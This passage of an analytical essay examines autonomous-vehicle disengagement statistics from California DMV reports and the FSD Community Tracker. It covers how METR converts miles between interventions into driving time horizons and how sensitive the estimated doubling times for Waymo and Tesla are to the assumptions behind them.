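After 2021, the commercial service distorts the series more than San Francisco does. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving in the state at 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Waymo's disengagement figures for 2023 to 2025 cover at most 11 million miles, less than a fifth as many. Waymo drove 3.7 million miles with safety drivers in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2025. For 2024, the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 3.9 million for all companies together.

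A company might test in one district until its cars go 30,000 miles between disengagements, then open a service there and move the test cars to a new district, where they go only 5,000. The service would then drive millions of miles at the better rate, but the state's figure for the company would drop to 5,000 because it covers only the test cars. If the company keeps expanding this way, the reported figure can stay level for years while its cars steadily improve.

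Waymo's figures of 17,060 miles per disengagement in 2022, 17,311 in 2023 and 19,234 in 2025 are therefore weak evidence that its progress has stalled. Waymo warned in its 2018 post that new territory and new skills would bring more disengagements, and argued that this was good because each one exposed a problem to fix.

The figure also depends on which test miles are counted. Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement uses only miles driven with a safety driver. Waymo also drove 1.2 million test miles with no driver that year, and including them would raise the figure to about 22,900.

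### When a good figure means little

Cruise drove 95,901 miles per disengagement in 2022, and EnSilica notes that eight of Cruise's nine disengagements were to avoid crashes that other drivers would have caused. In 2023, Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles with a safety driver. At the 2022 rate, it would have had about six, and the chance of having none was roughly one in 400. Either the software had improved a great deal or Cruise had changed what it reported.

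Other evidence from 2023 makes a dramatic improvement hard to believe. In August, Cruise cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine. In October, one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. There was an earlier warning in September and October 2017, when Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, according to Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*. A crash needn't involve a disengagement, particularly when someone hits the test car from behind, so the two counts measure different things.

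The highest averages often come from very few disengagements. Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, but it had only four disengagements, so the 95% interval runs from about 69,000 to 650,000 miles. AutoX, a Chinese company, ranked first in 2021 with one disengagement in 50,100 miles, and a second would have halved its average.

Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025 is too large to be chance, since it had 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against Uber's attempt to limit its legal liability, took the figures as evidence that Nuro's cars weren't ready. That may be right, but a move to harder routes, like Waymo's in 2021, would also produce a similar fall.

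### The companies' objections

In early 2020, the two top-ranked companies both criticized the ranking. Waymo posted on Twitter that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its system could do and did not distinguish its system from others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, had written in January that the idea that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use was "a myth". He acknowledged that the data gave the public a sense of what was happening, as GM Authority (2020) reported.

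One of Vogt's two main complaints was that safety drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other road users or out of caution, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the car was failing. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* describes the post in which he made the other, that the ranking rewards companies for testing where driving is easy. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving team and then ran the rival company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the ranking could also make safety drivers reluctant to switch the system on at a difficult moment.

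California's legal definition of a disengagement excluded takeovers that safety did not require, so the complaint about courtesy is weaker than it sounds. But companies applied the definition very differently. In 2020 Toyota reported a disengagement every 2.4 miles, Mercedes every 26 and Waymo every 29,945. It's hard to believe that Waymo's cars were more than 12,000 times as reliable as Toyota's. Apple alone accounted for 3,194 of the state's 6,570 disengagements in 2023.

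Easy routes are a more serious problem because the files don't record how hard each mile was. The DMV said the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology.

The companies publicised the figures when they looked good. In its post on the 2018 report, Waymo wrote that a lower disengagement rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. In February 2021, a year after Vogt's complaint, Cruise advertised that it had driven 28,520 miles per disengagement and had no disengagements in the last three months of the reporting year. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous transport, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous". He thought companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough, though the rule already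 required them to.

The reports' strength was that companies had to file them or risk losing their California permits. Waymo therefore had to disclose its bad year in 2021, whereas Tesla could stop publishing its monthly updates. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, and noted that Arizona and Florida had attracted testing partly by requiring no disclosure.

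The reports also cover every mile a company tested in the state, whereas the Tesla tracker depends on volunteers. Trained safety drivers are probably also more consistent than owners. I would trust the California series more than the tracker for following one company that tests in similar places over several years, but I would trust it very little for comparing companies.

### Why the state ended the reports

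On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that replaced disengagement reporting with other measures, including system failures, hard braking and stranded cars. It had published the last disengagement reports in February 2026, and they cover the period up to November 2025.

The California DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Industry commenters had argued that companies were spending effort reporting routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety. The DMV accepted this, and wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

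The old rule was narrower than the department's description, covering only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Waymo's 2016 filing quotes the DMV's original explanation that the definition was meant to exclude routine disengagements. But given rates like Toyota's, some companies do seem to have reported the way the department describes. A clearer definition might have fixed that. The other large gap was that companies didn't have to report disengagements in commercial service. A 2024 state bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have required them to, but the exemption was still in place when the reports ended.

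The new data aren't directly comparable with the old series because a safety driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure. A company could therefore report fewer takeovers with no change in its cars.

### Why METR did not use Waymo's figures

METR left Waymo out for lack of data. It noted that the company had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but said it was unclear how to interpret the claim. This is a little surprising, because Waymo's reports to California give figures of 5,128 miles for 2016 and 5,596 miles for 2017, along with the definition behind them. METR does not mention the state reports or say which data it lacked.

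The reports would have suited METR's method badly, though. METR gave city and highway driving equal weight, but the reports don't divide miles by type of road. METR would also have had to accept Waymo's judgement about which takeovers were needed for safety. By 2025, when METR published its estimate, the reports left out most of Waymo's driving in California because they didn't cover its commercial service.

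These are good reasons not to calculate a precise driving horizon for Waymo, but the reports allow a rough comparison with Tesla. Waymo drove 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025, about 22 times the 853 city miles per critical disengagement that the tracker shows for Tesla's v14.3. Even Waymo's 2016 figure, mostly from suburban streets, is six times as high as Tesla's. Some of the gap may come from Waymo's filtering, which removed thousands of takeovers a year, and some from Tesla owners' caution. The gap still supports METR's view that Waymo was probably far ahead.

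Waymo's data from 2016 to 2019 are the most useful for estimating a growth rate, because they predate the pandemic and the large expansion of testing in San Francisco. From 2022 onwards, Waymo tested on harder streets, and the figures exclude its commercial service. A single trend line fitted to both periods would therefore mix changes in the cars with changes in where Waymo tested them.

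## Converting miles between interventions into a time horizon

METR converts Tesla's miles between disengagements into a driving horizon using two assumed speeds, an assumed mix of roads and a factor of 0.69. Applied to the tracker's critical disengagements, this gives about six hours for v13 and 34 hours for v14. Plausible changes to the speeds or the overall mix of roads move the result by less than 40%, but counting all disengagements instead of only critical ones can make the horizon more than 40 times shorter.

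### METR's procedure

METR drops versions with few city or highway miles and weights city and highway driving equally. It assumes speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway, then multiplies the resulting mean time between failures (MTBF) by ln 2 (about 0.69) to get the time horizon.

Dropping versions with few miles removes figures that are mostly noise. When Musk praised v13's highway figure in January 2025, it was 723 miles per critical disengagement, and the tracker had only 8,000 miles of v13 driving. Even if all those miles had been on highways, they would have included only about 11 critical disengagements. A month later, the log had nearly doubled and the figure had dropped to 624, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*. A minimum number of failures would be a better filter than a minimum number of miles, because a very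 good version can cover many miles with only two or three failures.

### Where the factor of 0.69 comes from

A car that fails once every five hours on average has less than an even chance of driving five hours without failing. Some stretches between failures are far longer than five hours, which pulls the mean above the median. If the hazard rate is constant, the car has only a 37% chance of lasting five hours.

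To see why, divide a drive of t minutes into n short intervals. The chance of failing in any one of them is about t / (n × MTBF), so the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − t / (n × MTBF))ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter and n grows, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−t / MTBF)

where S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that the car has not failed by time t. The 50% horizon is the time at which S(t) equals one half. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

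t = MTBF × ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × MTBF

and for any other success probability p,

t = MTBF × ln(1/p)

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same formula for software tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), and points out that doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. A car with a 90% chance of getting through one hour has an 81% chance of getting through two. A constant hazard also means that a car that has just driven three hours without a failure is just as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just set off.

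### A worked example

Suppose a car fails once every 100 miles in the city and once every 1,000 miles on the highway.

- Failures in 1,000 city miles and 1,000 highway miles: 10 + 1 = 11
- Miles between failures: 2,000 / 11 ≈ 182
- Minutes per mile: 2 in the city and 1 on the highway, so 1.5 on average
- Mean time between failures: 182 × 1.5 ≈ 273 minutes
- 50% horizon: 273 × 0.693 ≈ 189 minutes

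The correct average uses the failure rates, one per 100 miles and one per 1,000 miles. Averaging the two distances instead gives (100 + 1,000) / 2 = 550 miles and a horizon of about nine and a half hours, which is three times too long. A car that went 550 miles between failures would fail fewer than four times in 2,000 miles, but this one fails 11 times.

When the rates are averaged properly, the combined figure depends mostly on the worse type of road. In the example, doubling the highway distance between interventions to 2,000 miles would raise the combined figure only from 182 miles to 190, while doubling the city distance to 200 miles would raise it to 333.

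This matters for the "exponential improvement" that Musk saw in v13. The highway distance had risen 8.5-fold, but the city distance that the tracker's owner gave Hetzner had only nearly doubled. If the car drives equal miles on both kinds of road, the combined distance rises from 34 miles to 76, or about 2.3-fold.

The same mistake is easy to make when averaging speeds. A car that drives equal miles at 30 and 60 miles an hour averages 40 miles an hour, because it spends two thirds of its time at the slower city speed. Using the simple average of 45 would shorten the horizon in the example from 189 minutes to 168.

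### The horizons of v13 and v14

Version 13.2.9 averaged 340 miles per critical disengagement. At 1.5 minutes per mile, that is 510 minutes between failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 353 minutes, or 5.9 hours. Considering sampling error alone, the horizon could be between about 5 and 7 hours.

In June 2026, the tracker showed 1,950 miles between failures for all v14 software combined. That is 2,925 minutes, which gives a horizon of about 34 hours. The distance includes the doubtful early results from v14.1, and without them the horizon would be nearer 30 hours.

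Both calculations use 1.5 minutes per mile, which assumes equal miles of city and highway driving, but the tracker's all-road distances depend on where its testers drove. With v14.3, the car went 853 city miles between critical disengagements, so with equal miles on each kind of road it could average at most 1,706 miles, even if it never had one on a highway. The tracker's all-road figure is 1,750, so its testers must have driven mostly on highways. If 42% of their miles were in the city, equal weighting would give about 1,530 miles and a horizon of 26 hours instead of 30.

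The correction is larger for v13.2. Combining its 217 city miles with the 624 highway miles from early 2025 gives 322 miles between interventions, or a horizon of 5.6 hours. Its all-road figure of 444 miles would give 7.7 hours.

### Critical disengagements or all of them

METR describes its input as the "mean distance between disengagements". Taken literally, that means all disengagements, but writers often use the same phrase for only the tracker's critical ones. The two counts give very different horizons, so anyone adding newer versions to METR's series should check its published code to see which one it used.

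| Version | 50% horizon, critical disengagements only | 50% horizon, all disengagements |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5.2 | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 13.2 | 7.7 hours | about 1.4 hours |
| 14.3 | 30 hours | about 43 minutes |

The first row uses early figures that Electrek reported from just over 2,500 miles of driving, with 35 miles per critical disengagement and 17 per disengagement of any kind. For the other two versions, the right-hand column is an estimate found by solving the survival formula for the mean distance between disengagements. On v14.3, 64.5% of drives had no disengagement, and the tracker's drives average about 18 miles. If S(18 miles) is 0.645, the mean distance is 18 / ln(1/0.645), or about 41 miles. The same calculation for v13.2 gives about 82 miles. These figures are rough because drives vary in length, but no reasonable correction would close the gap between 43 minutes and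 30 hours.

Even the right-hand column can overstate how long a car drives with no human input, because the FSD Community Tracker doesn't count nudges as disengagements. A driver who nudges the car along every few minutes can still log a drive with no disengagements.

### Horizons at higher success rates

A 50% chance of finishing a drive without a dangerous mistake is a strange standard for a car, but the general formula gives the horizon for any other success rate.

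| Chance of no critical disengagement | Multiple of the MTBF | v13 (340 miles) | v14 (1,950 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.9 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.105 | 54 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.010 | 5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |

Near the bottom of the table, each extra nine of reliability makes the horizon about ten times shorter. All the rows are calculated from a single measured number per version, so the 99% horizon adds no information beyond the 50% horizon.

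Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon in software. METR (2026) estimated that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Driving has the opposite problem, in that its 50% horizon is an extrapolation. About 1% of drives on v14.3 include a critical disengagement, and an average drive of 18 miles takes about 27 minutes at METR's speeds. The 99% horizon is thus about as long as an ordinary drive, and the tracker contains thousands of those. But hardly anyone drives 1,350 miles in one go, so the 34-hour figure for the 50% horizon comes from adding up many short drives and assuming that one very long drive would have critical disengagements at the same rate.

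Some standards for removing the driver also imply long time horizons. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs FSD at Tesla, has said that miles per critical intervention must match the distance people drive between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000 miles. By the formula, that is a 50% horizon of about 12,000 hours, or 33 years of driving an hour a day. This standard is stricter than matching the human collision rate, because many critical disengagements would not have ended in a collision.

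### When the hazard is not constant

METR had no estimate of the slope for driving, which is how quickly success falls as drives get longer. It considered this less serious than for other domains because the mean time between failures is a valid measure by itself. The mean is valid, but converting it into a 50% horizon requires knowing the shape of the survival curve, and multiplying by ln 2 is right only if the hazard is constant.

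Suppose half of all miles are on easy roads, where the car goes 2,000 miles between failures, and half are on hard roads, where it goes 200. The average failure rate is one per 364 miles, so METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 252 miles. That figure is correct if every drive alternates between the two kinds of road.

Now suppose that each drive stays on one kind of road, with half the drives of any given length on each. The chance that a drive of x miles succeeds is then

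S(x) = ½ e^(−x/200) + ½ e^(−x/2,000)

This falls to one half at about 360 miles, so the formula is 30% too low. The size of the error depends on the success rate:

| Chance of success | Horizon from the formula | True horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 miles | 3.7 miles |
| 80% | 81 miles | 88 miles |
| 50% | 252 miles | 360 miles |
| 20% | 585 miles | about 1,830 miles |

On short drives, only the average failure rate matters. As drives get longer, most of those on hard roads have already failed, and the ones still going are mainly on easy roads, where the failure rate is low. Ord similarly notes that when people attempting software tasks have different but constant failure rates, the group's survival curve falls more slowly than a single exponential. Mixing different failure rates in this way always makes the formula's horizon too short.

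The tracker's figures for California and Texas, 345 and 2,524 miles, differ by about this much. For a fleet that drove half its miles in each state, the formula would give a median of about 420 miles, but the true median would be about 560.

Roads also change within a drive. Most long trips start and end on city streets, with a highway in between. The car from the worked example fails every 100 city miles and every 1,000 highway miles. If every drive has five city miles at each end, the car has a 90% chance of getting through those ten miles. The drive can then include 593 highway miles before its overall chance of success falls to one half, which makes the horizon just over ten hours. METR's method gives the same car 189 minutes because it is based on a kind of drive few people ever make, 126 miles long with 63 of them in the city.

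Some causes of intervention could instead become more likely as a drive goes on. Dirt builds up on the cameras, night falls, and a tired driver may take over for smaller reasons. If such effects were strong, the formula would overestimate the horizon.

A direct test of whether the hazard is constant would group the tracker's drives by length and compare the share in each group that had a critical disengagement. With a constant hazard and 1,750 miles between failures, about 0.6% of 10-mile drives and 2.3% of 40-mile drives would have one. If the share for longer drives were much lower than that, a single average for miles between failures would be a poor summary, and a survival curve fitted to individual drives would be more accurate. It would also be closer to METR's method for software tasks, which fits success against task length.

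### How far each assumption moves the result

The table starts from the worked example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 189 minutes |
| 20 mph in cities, 65 on highways | 247 minutes |
| 40 mph in cities, 70 on highways | 149 minutes |
| 42% of miles in the city | 206 minutes |
| 27% of miles in the city | 257 minutes |
| Equal time on each kind of road, not equal miles | 231 minutes |
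| City streets only | 139 minutes |
| Highways only | 693 minutes |
| Five city miles at each end, the rest on highways | 613 minutes |
| Twice as many failures, as on v12.5.2 when counting all disengagements | 95 minutes |
| 5.4 times as many, as on v13.2 | 35 minutes |
| 43 times as many, as on v14.3 | about 4 minutes |

The city shares of 27% and 42% come from Tesla's own fleet, the first in early 2024 and the second, according to Motorhead, in the October 2026 safety report. Going from 27% to 42% shortens the horizon by only a fifth, partly because city driving is slower. In the example, the car fails ten times as often per mile in the city as on the highway, but only five times as often per minute.

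Using the wrong speeds would raise or lower every version's horizon by the same percentage, provided the mix of roads stayed fixed, but changing the definition of failure affects versions differently. Counting all disengagements halves the horizon of v12.5.2 but divides that of v14.3 by 43, so a series that switched counts partway through would show a false jump or drop.

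## Estimating how fast the driving horizon doubles

Tesla's driving horizon doubled about every 20 months up to v13 of its software, and adding v14 shortens the estimate to about a year. Each figure comes from a handful of versions, so both are very uncertain. Doubling times calculated from Waymo's reports to California range from 13 months to 17 years, depending on the years compared.

### Fitting a line to the horizons

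A horizon that doubles at a steady pace follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(h) = a + b × t

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date in years, a sets the level of the line, and b is the number of doublings per year.

A constant error leaves b unchanged, because multiplying every horizon by c only adds log₂(c) to a. The assumed speeds and the factor of 0.69 therefore do not affect b, and one can fit the line to miles directly.

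An error that grows over time changes b. If owners' increasing trust in the car inflated the distance between takeovers by a further 10% every year, it would add log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, doublings a year to b. METR's 0.6 would then correspond to a true rate of 0.46, or a doubling every 26 months.

The table gives the tracker's distances per critical disengagement on all roads, with approximate release dates.

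| Version | Release | Miles | Doublings since v10.12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | May 2022 | 128 | 0 |
| 11.4.4 | July 2023 | 208 | 0.70 |
| 12.3 | March 2024 | 177 | 0.47 |
| 12.5 | August 2024 | 273 | 1.09 |
| 13.2 | December 2024 | 444 | 1.79 |
| 14.1 | October 2025 | 9,263 | 6.18 |
| 14.2 | November 2025 | 1,642 | 3.68 |
| 14.3 | April 2026 | 1,750 | 3.77 |

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, compares how far each version lies from the average date and from the average number of doublings. For the four versions up to v13.2 that set a record when they came out (all but v12.3), the calculation is:

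- Dates, in years after the start of 2022: 0.4, 1.5, 2.6 and 2.9, with a mean of 1.85
- Doublings: 0, 0.70, 1.09 and 1.79, with a mean of 0.90
- Sum of (date − mean date) × (doublings − mean doublings): 2.46
- Sum of (date − mean date)²: 3.89
- Slope: 2.46 / 3.89 ≈ 0.63 doublings a year, or one every 19 months

### METR's estimate and its rule about records

The result is close to METR's 0.6 doublings a year, even though this fit, unlike METR's, does not give city and highway miles equal weight. But with only four data points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.07 to 1.2 doublings a year, so the doubling time could be as short as ten months or longer than a decade.

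In a preliminary version of the comparison, Thomas Kwa estimated that Tesla had improved sixfold in three years, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every 14 months. At METR's later rate, three years would give only a 3.5-fold improvement. METR doesn't explain the change, but Kwa had warned that the early data might have problems. With so few versions of Tesla's software to compare, a different choice of data could easily explain the difference.

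In every domain, METR fits its trend only to systems with a longer horizon than any earlier system. It uses a linear spline, a chain of straight segments that allows the growth rate to change. This restriction makes sense for language models, because people can keep using an older model if a new one performs worse. It makes less sense for Tesla, whose updates replace the software in the car, so a worse version leaves the owner with a worse car.

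The rule also favours lucky results. If five versions were equally good and each had about 100 recorded failures, the best-looking one would appear about 12% better than it was. With ten failures each, the exaggeration would be about 45%. Newer versions tend to have fewer recorded failures because better software fails less often per mile, so the exaggeration grows over time and makes the line steeper. METR excludes versions with few miles, which limits this problem.

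Sometimes the rule correctly removes a figure. Electrek's early figure for v12.5.2 was 35 miles per critical disengagement, while all v12.5 builds together later averaged 273. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because 2,500 miles at one critical disengagement per 35 miles would include about 70 of them. The early testers probably drove in harder places or classified more takeovers as critical.

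With v14, the rule would do more harm than good. It would keep v14.1's doubtful 9,263 miles and discard both v14.2 and v14.3.

### What v14 does to the estimate

The simplest way to update the estimate is to compare two versions. Miles between interventions rose from 128 in May 2022 to 395 for v13.2.9 three years later, which is 1.6 doublings, or one every 22 months. Even this estimate depends on the date of the tracker data. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported roughly 340 miles for the latest version, which would make the doubling time about 26 months. The 395 figure comes from the June 2026 data, after owners had logged more drives.

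If we instead end at the 1,950 miles that the tracker showed for all v14 software in June 2026, we get 3.9 doublings in 49 months, or one every 12 months. But June 2026 is the date of the tracker reading, and METR dates systems by release. Counting to v14's first release in October 2025 shortens the doubling time to about ten months.

Fitting a line to more versions gives a similar range:

| Versions in the fit | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
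|---|---|---|
| Record-setters up to v13.2 | 0.63 | 19 months |
| All versions up to v13.2 | 0.59 | 20 months |
| All versions except v14.1 | 1.05 | 11 months |
| All versions | 1.34 | 9 months |
| Record-setters, including v14.1 | 1.54 | 8 months |

Of the fits that include v14 releases, the one that omits v14.1 is the most reliable. Its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 21 months, which just includes METR's figure of 20 months. Nearly two of the fit's doublings came in the 16 months between v13.2 and v14.3, and a single jump is weak evidence that growth has permanently sped up.

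The tracker's monthly figures provide a check that doesn't require assigning a date to each software version. In a blog post analysing the tracker's database, Roth reproduces the share of drives without a critical disengagement for each month from February 2022 to May 2026. If the average drive stayed about the same length, one can convert each share into a failure rate with the survival formula and fit a line to the logarithm of the rates. Fitted over all 52 months, the distance between failures doubled every 16 months. Fitted only up to September 2025, just before v14, it doubled every 25 months.

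The monthly series also shows uneven progress. The share of drives with no critical disengagement was 94.3% in February 2023 and 95.0% in September 2025. Almost all the improvement came in 2022 and after v14 arrived. The monthly figures lag behind Tesla's best version because they include owners with older cars and older software. Even so, a steady doubling time describes the record poorly, because progress plateaued for two and a half years.

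The growth rate also depends on which failures are counted. Assuming drives of 18 miles, the tracker's shares imply about 32 miles between disengagements of any kind on v12.3 and 97 on v14.2, a doubling every 13 months. The distance falls to 41 miles on v14.3, so measuring from v12.3 to v14.3 gives a doubling time of almost six years. Over that same period, however, the distance per critical disengagement rose tenfold.

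Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports that the first customers received v15, the newest version, on 21 November 2026 and that Tesla planned a wider release in December. Tesla says v15 improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold. Electrek estimated that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, roughly 25 times the tracker's 1,950.

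Adding that figure to the trend would cut the doubling time since 2022 to about six months. But Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that Tesla gives neither the starting figure nor the driving conditions. Given what happened to v14.1's early result, v15 should stay out of the trend until ordinary owners have driven many miles with it.

### Roth's forecast for 2031

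Roth fits a line to the tracker's data and finds a doubling time of 0.97 years. Extending the line, he forecasts that Tesla's fleet will become as reliable as Waymo's was when Waymo removed its safety drivers around 2031, with a 90% interval from 2030 to 2033.

Although the database covers 93 builds, the forecast uses only six points. Five are the builds with the most data in each major version, and the sixth is the average for all v14 software. Each point has half the weight of the next newer one, so the newest has 51% of the total weight and the newest two have 76%. With equal weights, the six points give a doubling time of 14 months.

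The last two points also overlap, because the v14 average includes results from both v14.1 and v14.2.2.5, the build used for the fifth point. Leaving out the average lengthens the doubling time from just under 12 months to about 15.

Several of the dates are wrong too. Roth's code dates v11.4.4 to mid-2022, v12.6.4 to mid-2023 and v13.2.9 to mid-2024, but they came out in mid-2023, early 2025 and spring 2025, respectively. With the right dates, the jump from v13 to v14 took less than a year, and the weighted doubling time drops to about eight and a half months.

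These two problems happen to cancel. Correcting the early dates and leaving out the v14 average gives about 12 months, almost the same as Roth's result. The estimate is therefore reasonable, but a few small choices can move it between eight and 15 months, and the forecast interval doesn't reflect them. The interval's formula also treats the weights as measures of precision, as if the newest point had one thirty-second of the variance of the oldest, but Roth chose them to emphasise recent progress.

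The threshold is less certain than the growth rate. Roth takes Waymo's figure as 30,000 city miles between disengagements, close to what it reported to California for 2020. He converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads by assuming that 62% of the tracker's miles are in the city. The tracker's figures rule out that share. At one critical disengagement per 853 city miles, a car with 62% of its miles in the city could average at most about 1,380 miles between critical disengagements on all roads, even if it never had one on a highway, but the tracker shows 1,750 for v14.3.

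Comparing city miles with city miles avoids the conversion. The gap between 853 and 30,000 is 35-fold, compared with 25-fold in Roth's calculation. At his growth rate, the larger gap delays the crossing by only about six months.

No conversion can correct for the difference in definitions. Tesla owners decide which disengagements count as critical in the FSD Community Tracker, while Waymo used a simulator to filter its takeovers. If the same filtering removed three quarters of Tesla's critical disengagements, Tesla would be two doublings closer and the forecast date would be about two years earlier.

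Other choices move the date further:

- At METR's 20 months per doubling, Tesla would reach 48,000 miles in early 2034.
- At Roth's rate, the 700,000 miles implied by Elluswamy's standard would take until late 2034.
- If Tesla's claim for v15 is right and the tracker's v14 average is its baseline, the car reached about 48,750 miles in November 2026 and has already passed the threshold.

Roth also forecasts dates for individual states, from about 2030 for Texas to 2035 for Oregon, by applying the national growth rate to each state's current figure. He doesn't test whether the states improve at the same rate.

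### Waymo's doubling time depends on the years

California's reports use a legal definition of disengagement and cover more years, but they give an even wider range of growth rates. Each row below compares the first and last years of the period.

| Period | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 1,244 to 29,945 | 13 months |
| 2017 to 2020 | 5,596 to 29,945 | 15 months |
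| 2016 to 2019 | 5,128 to 13,219 | 26 months |
| 2018 to 2025 | 11,017 to 19,234 | almost 9 years |
| 2022 to 2025 | 17,060 to 19,234 | 17 years |

The most reliable period is 2016 to 2019, because it avoids the small count of 2020 and the later changes in where Waymo tested. A line fitted to all four years gives a doubling every 24 months, slightly slower than METR's rate for Tesla.

The doubling time also depends on which disengagements are counted. Between 2015 and 2023, Waymo's miles per disengagement doubled every 25 months. Counting only takeovers by safety drivers lengthens the doubling time to about five years.

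### Models of recurring failures

Yearly averages discard most of the information in California's files. From December 2017, companies reported the date of every disengagement and each car's monthly mileage. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used two years of these records, which included a total of 479 disengagements for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI.

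Hong and colleagues used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which is a model of repeated events whose rate can change over time:

expected events per day = λ(t) × miles driven that day

The function λ(t) is the number of events per mile on date t. If it falls, the cars are becoming more reliable, regardless of how many miles the company drives. This is compatible with the constant hazard in the previous section, because the rate can stay constant during each drive and still fall over months as the company improves the software. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for planning road tests in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a constant rate if the system stays the same and a changing rate if the company updates it during the test.

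The researchers tried three formulas for λ(t) from software engineering, called reliability-growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as programmers find and fix bugs. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can follow the data without assuming a particular formula.

Cruise's rate fell from about 0.2 events per 1,000 miles to 0.05 over the two years. The parameters of the Gompertz model, the formula that best fit Cruise's data, imply that the distance between events doubled about every ten months. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. The paper reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05, but the published parameters describe a curve that rises from 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months, then falls to about 0.06.

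Two of the formulas fit Waymo's data equally well but make very different predictions for its future. In the Gompertz model, the distance between events eventually doubles at a steady pace, which would be every nine months for Waymo. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the distance grows by the same number of miles each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. On the AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the models scored 2,769.70 and 2,769.78 respectively, where lower is better.

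Two years of data from the leading company were therefore not enough to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. The Gompertz curve, if extended to the end of 2025, predicts that Waymo would drive about three million miles between disengagements, but its test cars averaged 19,234. The change in where Waymo tested explains some of this more than 150-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

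Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others after accounting for mileage. They found almost no sign of this at any of the four companies, which supports pooling a fleet's miles, as all the estimates above do.

### Monthly fits and overdispersion

A simpler model makes the doubling time easier to read off. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, added up the same 479 events by company and month. They assumed that the number of events in a month follows a Poisson distribution with this mean:

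expected events = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here t is the month, α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. If β is negative, the distance between events doubles every 0.693 / −β months. Cruise's β of −0.072 gives a doubling time of 9.6 months. The intervals below follow from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | Events | β | Doubling time | 95% interval |
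|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 | 33 months | from doubling every 13 months to halving every 67 |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 | 9.6 months | 7 to 14 months |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 | 4.7 months | 3 to 11 months |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 | none | from doubling every 19 months to halving every 13 |

Cruise's result agrees with its yearly averages, which rose 134% from 2018 to 2019, equivalent to doubling in about ten months. Waymo shows no clear trend, but the interval for its doubling time is wide enough to include METR's estimate of 20 months for Tesla, so the result does not show that Waymo had stopped improving.

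The errors would have been smaller if disengagements had occurred independently, as in a Poisson distribution. Real counts often vary by more than the square root of the expected number, which is called overdispersion. A new bug or a week of testing around a difficult junction can cause a cluster of disengagements, leaving months without a cluster below average.

To measure this, Pan and colleagues took the squared difference between the actual and expected counts for each month and divided it by the expected count. They added up these values and divided the total by the number of months minus two, because the model had two fitted parameters. The result, φ, should be about 1 for Poisson data. It was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

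The correction, known as a quasi-Poisson model, multiplies each standard error by the square root of φ. Waymo's standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.016, which moves its slope of −0.021 from nearly two standard errors from zero, which looked like weak evidence of improvement, to only 1.3. In effect, Waymo's 224 events contain as much information as about 110 independent ones, and Pony AI's 43 as much as about 14.

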